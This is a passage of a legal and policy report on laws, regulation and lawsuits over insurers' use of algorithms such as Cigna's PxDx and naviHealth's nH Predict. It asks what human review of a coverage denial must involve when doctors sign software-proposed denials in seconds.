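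UMR settled before a court made a final ruling on the central legal question, but the case still shows how the department interpreted the law. The department objected that nobody had assessed whether each patient needed the service, and adding a doctor's signature to each denial would not have resolved that objection. The department has also inquired into Cigna's process, though an inquiry is not a finding that Cigna broke the rules.

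### A voluntary pledge and bills in Congress

In June 2025, insurers pledged to have a clinician review every prior authorization denial made on clinical grounds. The pledge adds little in Medicare Advantage, where the law already requires such a review. It could matter more in employer plans, because the Labor Department's regulation does not require a clinician for the first decision. But the pledge is voluntary, and breaking it does not in itself violate a federal rule. It also covers only prior authorization, so it would not have applied to PxDx.

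Congress could turn the pledge into law and specify what the review must involve. The Reducing Medically Unnecessary Delays in Care Act, a 2025 House bill, would require a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty to make prior authorization decisions in Medicare, including Medicare Advantage. The requirement would improve the reviewer's competence but would not guarantee enough time or access to the record. The Seniors Deserve SMARTer Care Act, also from 2025, would stop the WISeR pilot without defining a proper review.

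A bill could define human review by its content, requiring the clinician to examine the relevant parts of the record and state which facts about the patient justify the denial. A minimum review time would be easier to write into law but would not suit every case. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

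## What state laws require of the human reviewer

State legislatures have gone further than Congress in defining the human reviewer's job. KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage review as of April 28, 2026. Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists them as Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Colorado, Georgia and Iowa came later, bringing the total to at least 12. Arizona would be a thirteenth, but KFF probably left it out because its law does not mention AI.

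Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at Holland & Knight, found in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that the laws passed in 2026 share the principle that an insurer can't rely on AI as the sole basis for denying care. That is a fair summary of the minimum, but the laws differ widely in what they require of the person who signs the denial. Some require only that a qualified person make the denial or that software not be its sole basis. Others require the reviewer to consider particular facts about the patient or to exercise independent judgement. These differences matter when a doctor signs a software-proposed denial after a few seconds without opening the patient's file.

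### A qualified person must make the denial

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* sets a stricter standard from January 2027, requiring the reviewer of a doctor's prior authorization request to be a physician in the same or a similar specialty. The reviewer must sign a statement of the reasons for a denial, and the insurer's review organization must attest to the reviewer's training and expertise, but no one has to attest that the reviewer read the file.

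If a state requires only that a doctor with the right license make the decision, a doctor who spends seconds on a denial can comply, because that doctor formally made it. A regulator could argue that someone who only signs a program's result hasn't decided anything, but would need evidence that the doctor made no assessment, because license records and the name on the denial would both support the insurer.

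Some states restrict the software rather than the reviewer. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, and from replacing the health care provider's role in the decision. An insurer whose software only proposes denials can argue that a doctor still issues them.

That argument is weaker in Texas, which in 2025 barred software from making a denial "wholly or partly". If the doctor only signed the denial, the software surely made at least part of the decision. However, an earlier version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would also have barred software from suggesting or recommending a denial. Legislators removed those words, so an insurer could argue that they meant to allow recommendations. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) reads the final law as requiring a qualified human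 to make the determination, which leaves open how much the human has to do. To prove a breach, a regulator would probably have to show that the doctor accepted the software's result without assessing it.

### Software may not be the sole basis

Iowa allows AI to do the initial review of a prior authorization request, but AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying one on medical grounds. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) similarly bars AI from being the "sole means" of denying care and bars insurers from using algorithms to deny care on medical grounds "without human review".

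The two phrases differ in meaning. If the hurried doctor's only reason to deny was the software's recommendation, that recommendation was the sole basis for the denial, but arguably not the sole means, because the insurer also needed the doctor's signature. Even under Iowa's wording, the insurer can say that the doctor glanced at the diagnosis and remembered the policy. A regulator would need to establish what the doctor relied on, using records of what was on the screen, logs of which files the doctor opened, and the doctor's testimony.

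Georgia's legislators replaced a sole-basis rule with a weaker requirement. An earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, barred software from being the "sole basis" of a denial. The final version, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, bars software from issuing a denial until a clinical peer "participates" in a review, and from "supersed[ing] the judgment" of that peer. The text requires only participation, although Silverboard and colleagues describe the law as requiring a licensed provider's review and approval. A doctor who signs within seconds has arguably participated, and software can't supersede the judgment of a doctor who agrees with it. Of all these laws, Georgia's would probably be the hardest to enforce against a doctor who reviews denials in seconds.

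A law's wording also affects which tools it covers. Washington's definition of AI covers machine learning and related technologies, so a fixed list of codes like Cigna's PxDx would not count as AI there, although it would probably count as an algorithm. California's law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would make no difference there.

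### The reviewer must consider facts about the patient

California and Washington also require, in almost identical words, that the reviewer decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical or other clinical history and individual clinical circumstances.

The hurried doctor violates this wording most clearly, because a doctor who never opened the record can't have considered a history that appears only there. A regulator could prove the violation with a log showing that the record stayed closed, without knowing what the doctor was thinking. If the insurer never obtained the record, the regulator wouldn't need a log. Review time would be useful supporting evidence.

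An insurer could argue that the patient's history didn't apply to a simple test, since both laws require the reviewer to consider it "as applicable". This defence works when nothing in the history could change the decision, but it would be weak for vitamin D tests under Cigna's recent policies, where coverage depends partly on whether the patient has had a deficiency before.

The insurer could also say that the doctor considered the patient's history by reading a nurse's summary. The California and Washington laws don't mention summaries, so a doctor who spends a minute on a good one may comply. But both laws place the duty on the professional who decides, while the Medicare Advantage rules place it on the insurer. An insurer would therefore find it harder under the state laws to defend a doctor who hadn't read anything by showing that a nurse had reviewed the whole file.

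Several states have a similar requirement for the software itself. California and Washington require an AI tool to use the patient's own history and circumstances, and not to base its result solely on group data. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), Colorado will do the same from January 2027. Maryland joins the items in its list of acceptable information with "or", so a tool there could comply by using only the circumstances the provider described.

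These rules may produce better recommendations, but they don't require anyone to check the recommendations. An insurer could buy software that reads every page of the record and still let its doctors sign the results without reading them.

### The reviewer must exercise independent judgement

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a request on medical grounds. During the review, the director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses much the same words about judgement and reliance, but does not require an individual review. A sponsor of the Utah law argued in Deseret News (2026) that denials should not rest on "unchecked recommendations".

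Unlike a law that restricts only AI, Arizona's law would apply to a director who simply pastes in a nurse's wording, because its phrase "any other source" includes nurses as well as software. Debby Day said some colleagues at Cigna did this.

Arizona's wording also comes closest to banning batch sign-off. A director who approves 50 denials with one click has not reviewed them individually, and the insurer's system would probably have recorded the click.

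A director who opens 50 proposed denials one at a time and spends three seconds on each is harder to catch. Such a director seems to be relying solely on the software, but Arizona's law doesn't mention the medical record or list any facts to consider. It requires the director to review "the denial", so the insurer could argue that an experienced doctor read the proposal and agreed with it. A regulator would have to infer whether the doctor's judgement was independent, using review times and access logs or the doctor's response to planted errors.

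Utah's law lets a reviewer who is unfamiliar with the patient's condition consult a specialist, and then seems to excuse the reviewer from exercising independent medical judgement. The reviewer still may not rely solely on the specialist's recommendation, so it isn't clear what they are supposed to add to it.

An earlier version of Arizona's bill would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. It would also have made denying a claim without individual review unprofessional conduct, which could have put a doctor's license at risk. Neither provision is in the final law.

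A bill in the Hawaii Legislature would combine the two strongest duties. A licensed provider would have to consider the same three kinds of facts as in California, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from software or anyone else. Proof that the provider never opened the file would be enough to show a breach. The bill would also cover a doctor who opened the file but deferred to the software.

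### Which laws cover bills after treatment

Several of these laws would not apply to PxDx, because they cover only decisions made before treatment.

| State | In force | Main duty | Prior authorization | Post-treatment claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2025 | Qualified person considers listed facts | Yes | Yes |
| Texas | September 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 | Software may not make a denial, even partly | Yes | Yes |
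| Maryland | October 1, 2025 | Software may not deny care | Yes | Apparently |
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Qualified person considers listed facts; AI not the sole means | Yes | No |
| Arizona | July 1, 2026 | Individual review and independent judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026; reviewer rules from January 2027 | AI not the sole basis; specialist signs | Yes | No |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | Clinical peer participates | Yes | Unclear |
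| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Independent judgement | Yes | No |

California's law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Texas defines a denial to include services already "provided", and Arizona's law has a separate section for claims. In Washington, reviewers no longer have to consider the patient's history once the treatment has taken place and only payment remains to be decided. If an insurer's doctors signed PxDx-style denials in batches today, California's and Arizona's laws would give a regulator the clearest grounds to act.

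Two states have recently regulated downcoding, in which an insurer pays a bill as if the provider had performed a simpler, cheaper service. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding a claim solely on the basis of AI unless a health care professional reviews the patient's medical record. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision and will bar insurers from basing one solely on diagnosis codes. Although downcoding is not a denial for lack of medical necessity, Indiana expressly requires a review of the medical record in these AI-based cases, while Arizona does not expressly require one even when an insurer refuses treatment.

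### No minimum review time

No state law or regulator's guidance now in force appears to set a minimum review time, require insurers to log how long reviewers spend on a case, or explicitly ban batch denials. The time limits in these laws are deadlines, such as California's five business days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

The new reporting rules also do not require insurers to report how long a reviewer spends on each request. Insurers in Utah will have to report the average and median time from receiving a request to deciding it, which includes time in a queue. In Washington, they will report the percentage of prior authorization denials made with the help of AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Maryland requires a quarterly report that includes whether an insurer used software in making its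 denials, and a 2026 law lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials. These figures could help a regulator choose which insurers to examine, but they would not show whether a doctor read anything before a denial.

Arizona no longer requires the medical director to sign a written prior authorization denial, though the insurer must keep a record of which director was responsible, according to a bulletin summarized in ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Losing the signature matters little, but a record of which documents the director opened would be more useful than the director's name.

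A proposal in the Wisconsin Legislature's *AB50* came closer to requiring that someone read the file. It would bar an insurer from rejecting a claim without "reviewing all relevant medical records or consulting qualified experts". Because of the "or", an insurer could comply by consulting a doctor who hadn't seen the records.

Some states give the treating doctor a way to question a reviewer. In California, a denial sent to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. From 2027, a doctor in Iowa whose prior authorization request is denied can ask for a conversation with a qualified reviewer, which must take place within seven business days of the denial notice. These calls would be awkward for a reviewer who never opened the file, because the treating doctor knows the case. But the doctor has to find the time to call, and Iowa doesn't specify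 that the reviewer on the phone must be the one who signed the denial.

A requirement to log when reviewers open patient records could apply to every case, though no single minimum review time would suit them all. Without these logs, regulators will find it hard to enforce even California's requirement that reviewers consider the patient's history, unless the insurer admits that its doctors never had the record.

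### What regulators have done

State officials criticized PxDx soon after its review times became public. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, had called it "abhorrent" to routinely deny claims for profit. Kreidler and other regulators were searching their complaint records for signs of automatic denials. California's insurance department said it was looking closely at how insurers handled claims, and Delaware's said it would likely take a closer look. Two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain its process to regulators and correct what it called "mischaracterizations".

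Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said it was "hard to imagine" that a review lasting only seconds complied even with California law at the time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurance commissioners eye Cigna following report of physicians denying claims*.

California fined Cigna $500,000 in September 2025 for denying claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgement, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *12 payers recently fined by states*. The fine probably concerned PxDx, which fits the description, but Becker's doesn't name the system.

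The fine suggests that a rule requiring a qualified person may require more than it explicitly states. Before SB 1120, California already required a licensed professional to make medical denials. If the regulator relied on that older rule, it evidently believed that a doctor who exercises no judgement has not made the decision.

The $500,000 fine is small for a company of Cigna's size. Cigna expected to save roughly $135 on each denied nerve test, so about 3,700 denials would save it as much as the fine. In early 2022, its doctors signed that many PxDx denials nationwide in about half a working day. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the fine covers only one state, but a penalty of this size gives an insurer little financial reason to start reading files. Iowa's new law will allow the commissioner to impose a more serious penalty, suspending a company's authority to conduct reviews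 if it repeatedly breaks the rules.

Other enforcement has concerned matters that are easier to document. Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatically downcoding claims for office visits and similar services, according to ADA News' *Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding, issues $80,000 fine*. The violation was how Cigna reduced the payments, so the state did not have to decide whether a doctor had used judgement.

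The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Order* (2026) describes a routine examination that sampled 36 initial denials by Memorial Hermann's commercial health plan. In five, the plan had not given the treating provider a reasonable opportunity to discuss the case before the denial. In eight, it had failed to provide a required telephone number. An examiner can see these mistakes in the paperwork, but the paperwork may not show whether a reviewer spent two seconds or 20 minutes on a case before signing the denial. Texas now lets its commissioner inspect an insurer's use of automated decision systems at any time, so a future examination could include system logs, if the insurer keeps them.

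### Employer plans outside state law

Even the strictest state law does not cover the many workers in self-funded employer plans, because ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance law. KFF expects ERISA would also override state AI laws on the review of those plans' claims.

California requires a licensed professional to consider a patient's history before Cigna refuses to pay under a policy it sold to an employer, but not under a self-funded plan that Cigna only administers. Federal rules apply to self-funded plans, and they don't require a clinician for the first decision. Two neighbors with Cigna cards can therefore have different protections for the same blood test. Cigna could use the same procedure for both, and a strict state law would then protect both patients, but the state can't require Cigna to do so.

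The exemption is meant to let an employer with workers in 30 states offer one plan under one set of rules. But it also leaves patients in these plans with weaker protection.

States can extend their laws to some other groups. Washington's law also covers state employees' health plans, and its legislature says it intends to add Medicaid managed care as soon as feasible.

### The federal effort to override state AI laws

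The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI, which could include these laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December that year, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration then recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws.

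As of May 2026, Congress had not done so, and KFF called it an open question whether the federal government can override state consumer protections in this area. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* explains that an executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue but can't override state law by itself. Insurers therefore still have to comply with state laws in force unless a court blocks them or Congress acts.

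The administration argues that a patchwork of state requirements makes the United States less competitive. Its order describes "a race with adversaries", according to Tahir and Sausser in *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. An insurer operating in Washington, Arizona and Georgia does have to meet three different requirements for what its doctors must do, and a single federal standard would be simpler.

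The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, replies that states are acting because no enforceable federal framework exists. It worries that the threat of lawsuits will push states towards weaker laws that insurers can evade more easily. The dispute doesn't follow party lines. Tahir and Sausser place Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Maryland's Democratic leaders on one side, and Trump and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, on the other.

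Competitiveness is a weak argument against requiring human review. Requiring a doctor to read a patient's history before denying care doesn't stop companies from building better models or insurers from using them to approve requests in seconds. The argument for uniformity is stronger, but it supports replacing the state laws with a federal standard, not simply removing them.

The administration's recommendations would also preserve general state consumer protection laws, but it is unclear whether rules on coverage review would qualify. A law that never mentions AI would probably be the safest from a federal override. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement applies whether the recommendation comes from a program or a nurse, so it would be difficult to attack as an AI law. California's older rule that only a qualified professional may deny care also applies whether or not software is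 involved. However, California's more specific duty to consider the patient's history is in the part of the statute that regulates AI, so an override would be more likely to reach it.

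## What courts have said about who made the decision

Insurers often promise in their plan documents that a clinician will decide claims, and several groups of patients have sued over that promise. The legal question is whether an insurer keeps it when a medical director signs a result that software produced.

No court has heard the evidence and ruled on who made the decision. UMR settled with the Labor Department before a final ruling, so the closest a court has come is a preliminary ruling on PxDx, the code-matching system Cigna applies to bills after treatment.

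### The medical director who "pushes the button"

Six patients brought the California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in July 2023. They allege that their policies promised a decision "by a Medical Director" and that PxDx made the decision instead. ERISA governs their plans and requires whoever administers a plan to follow its terms.

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the patients' own allegation that its doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches. Cigna argued that if doctors issued the denials, then medical directors made the decisions, as the plans required. On this reading, the clause requires a medical director to decide but doesn't specify what the director must read or how long the review must take.

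Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument on March 30 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When a plan lets its administrator interpret the terms, a court normally overturns an interpretation only if it is unreasonable, which lawyers call an abuse of discretion. Drozd assumed that this lenient test applied but found that Cigna failed it, because the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

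Drozd cited an older disability insurance case in which the plan covered people who couldn't perform "each and every" duty of their job. Read literally, that could exclude anyone able to do a single trivial task. Only someone practically unconscious would qualify, so this reading would fit the plan's words but make its promise of coverage worthless.

The reasoning is persuasive on the facts the patients alleged. If any click counts as a decision, the promise that a medical director will decide adds almost nothing to a system that denies claims by itself. Cigna could reply that a doctor can still stop a batch that looks wrong. That has some value, but it is much less than deciding each claim.

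The patients also relied on California's older rule that only a licensed professional may deny care on medical grounds. Cigna again answered that its doctors made the denials. In this separate part of the order, Drozd wrote that doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm, but he did not say how many seconds would be enough.

Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California rule. Drozd disagreed because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, and this one changes what an insurer may sell. Insurers can't offer Californians a lower premium in return for accepting decisions by software. Under that reasoning, the rule protects people whose employer buys a policy from an insurer, but probably not those in self-funded plans.

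### What the order left open

At that stage Drozd had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so the order does not establish that any director signed without reviewing. If Cigna proves that its directors looked at each claim first, as it says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, the court will face the harder question of whether a brief look at billing codes amounts to a medical director's decision.

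Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend their complaint. Suzanne Kisting-Leung had pointed to a Cigna coverage policy under which an ultrasound like hers can be medically necessary. Drozd held that a coverage policy is not the plan, and that none of the six patients had identified a plan term entitling them to payment. They apparently chose not to amend, since Cigna answered the existing complaint in May 2025.

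Kisting-Leung, after whom the best-known PxDx lawsuit is named, and two other patients also lost their legal claims about PxDx. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy, and that Cigna had sent no such letter for these three. The patients offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd found that their insurance claims had not gone through PxDx.

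Drozd applied the summary judgment standard to that one factual question, which may be why some press reports wrongly called the whole order a summary judgment for Cigna. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* both have accurate headlines, though the two seem to conflict.

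### Where the Cigna lawsuits stand

Only two of the six patients, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were still plaintiffs in August 2026. Drozd ruled that Rentsch had waited too long to bring most of his legal claims, partly because a denial letter had mentioned PxDx years earlier. Drozd let the claim for breach of ERISA duties continue because it wasn't clear that Rentsch actually knew how Cigna had reviewed his insurance claims until he read ProPublica's article in 2023.

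The patients requested a class action on October 30, according to Hoff, but the request has so far produced no new figure for review times. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* would give them until March 2027 to answer Cigna's response. The existing schedule sets the trial for November 30, 2027.

A parallel case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it the following March, arguing that the suit relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood the denial process, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The two cases now share much of their evidence, with Cigna searching the same employees' files for both and each of its witnesses testifying only once. But the Connecticut judge does not have to follow Drozd's reading of the medical director clause, so the two courts could reach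 different results on the same evidence.

### What UnitedHealth promised its members

The Lokken lawsuit is about decisions to stop covering nursing-facility care while the patient is still there. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes Gene Lokken as a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need to stay, took the place of the physicians who were supposed to decide.

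In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and had not mentioned AI. Tunheim treated this as a matter of "basic contract principles", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. A court can decide whether the insurer kept its promises without deciding whether Medicare should have covered a longer stay. Tunheim later confirmed that the patients can sue only over terms in the plan documents.

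The patients suing UnitedHealth may find their case harder to prove than the one against Cigna. UnitedHealth says medical directors judge each patient's case before a denial. If so, they aren't just pushing a button, and Drozd's reasoning wouldn't settle the matter. The patients would have to show that physicians followed the forecast so routinely that they weren't really deciding. A physician who reads the record for ten minutes and then agrees with the forecast has probably kept the promise, even if anchoring influenced the result.

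UnitedHealth wanted the case to begin with whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the named patients. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting the case would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. That narrow question would have suited UnitedHealth, because a physician's name on each denial could seem to answer it if no one examined how the physicians worked.

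### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

On March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which records the patients could have (*Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Nursing-facility records since January 2017 | Records on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict |
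| nH Predict | Its design, goals and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Expected savings on post-acute care | Company-wide revenue and profit |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Discipline records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of it | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

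UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins required it to produce the older records because a change in training, incentives or denials after that date could be circumstantial evidence that the tool had changed how decisions were made.

Staff evaluations and discipline records may matter most. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. A coordinator held to that target would have very little room to use their own judgment about the patient. HEALTH CARE un-covered is critical of the industry, but the staff records should show whether naviHealth enforced such a target.

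UnitedHealth missed the first deadline for producing the records, March 30, and blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the patients accepted the delay on condition that their own expert deadline also moved. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted UnitedHealth a further extension in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

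In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because part of the price was for a review they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to CMS. The patients cite an earlier Minnesota ruling that the doctrine did not bar claims over a practice the company had never disclosed to the regulator.

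On September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence and moved the patients' expert deadline to October 14, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026). She did not rule on whether the defence is correct. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, includes no ruling on a class action or on who made the decisions.

### The case against Humana

Humana members filed a similar lawsuit over nH Predict and post-acute care in Kentucky in December 2023. According to the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the court dismissed their claims under state statutes in August 2025 but let four others go ahead: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The Humana members have a wider case than the UnitedHealthcare members, though fraud is usually harder to prove than breach of contract.

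The plaintiffs also accuse Humana of gaming the appeals process. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarizes their allegation that Humana agrees to pay when a patient takes an appeal to an administrative law judge, so no case reaches the Medicare Appeals Council and nobody examines nH Predict. If this is true, the most persistent patients get paid and the practice continues for everyone else. But an insurer might also pay at that stage because the patient had a good case. Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* lists only scheduling and status papers for 2026, up to July.

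### What the records could show about time per case

The Cigna evidence could settle whether the 1.2-second figure is right. If the system stored the time of each signature, 50 denials signed in the same second would prove that the director signed them as a batch. If the times differ, the gap between signatures limits how long the director could have spent on a claim. Witnesses can also explain where the figure came from and whether directors could open a medical record from the PxDx screen.

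If each of the 3 million members of the proposed class had just one denial, and doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each, they would have spent 1,000 hours in total, or about half a working year for one person.

The UnitedHealth order does not specifically require records of time per case, but the patients may be able to estimate that time. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to identify employees involved in issuing the notices that end coverage. If one medical director handled 8,000 such cases in a 2,000-hour working year, the director could have spent at most 15 minutes on each case, on average. The evaluations might also include a handle time or a productivity score like Cigna's.

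Much of this may stay private because the parties in the UnitedHealth case have asked the court to keep some documents sealed, and a settlement could end any of these lawsuits before trial.

### Why promises have carried these cases further than medical claims

A patient needs evidence about their own condition and the plan's terms to show that a denial was medically wrong, but showing that a promised doctor didn't decide takes evidence about the insurer's procedure, which may be the same for everyone. This difference matters greatly in a class action. To check whether each denial was medically wrong, someone would have to read every patient's file, and for 3 million people with ten-page files, that would take 850,000 hours at 17 minutes per file. A court could rely on a sample, but it would still have to work out which individuals had been wrongly denied.

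Medicare law adds another obstacle, because patients who dispute a coverage decision normally have to finish the official appeals before they can sue. UnitedHealth still maintains that the Lokken plaintiffs failed to do so and that federal law overrides all their claims, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025). The contract claims have survived so far because they concern the insurer's own promise, which is separate from Medicare's coverage rules.

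The Lokken complaint says that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials, which HEALTH CARE un-covered identifies as the source of the "90% error rate" widely attributed to nH Predict. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so successful appeals amount to fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials. The contract claims don't depend on how many of the other denials were wrong.

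A patient who proves that an insurer broke its promise of review may still not recover the cost of care. Drozd held that the Cigna patients can at least seek an injunction to change how Cigna handles claims, which would help future patients more than past ones. In the UnitedHealth case, if a member paid $600 a year in premiums and the promised review was worth 5% of that, the overpayment would be $30, while a nursing-facility stay costs about $16,000. The patients have also proposed damages for the breach itself, which could be larger.

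A contract claim also depends on what the insurer chose to promise. Cigna and an employer could rewrite a self-funded plan to say that software decides certain claims, and future patients could then no longer sue because a medical director hadn't made the decision. Cigna couldn't avoid the duty that way in a policy sold in California.
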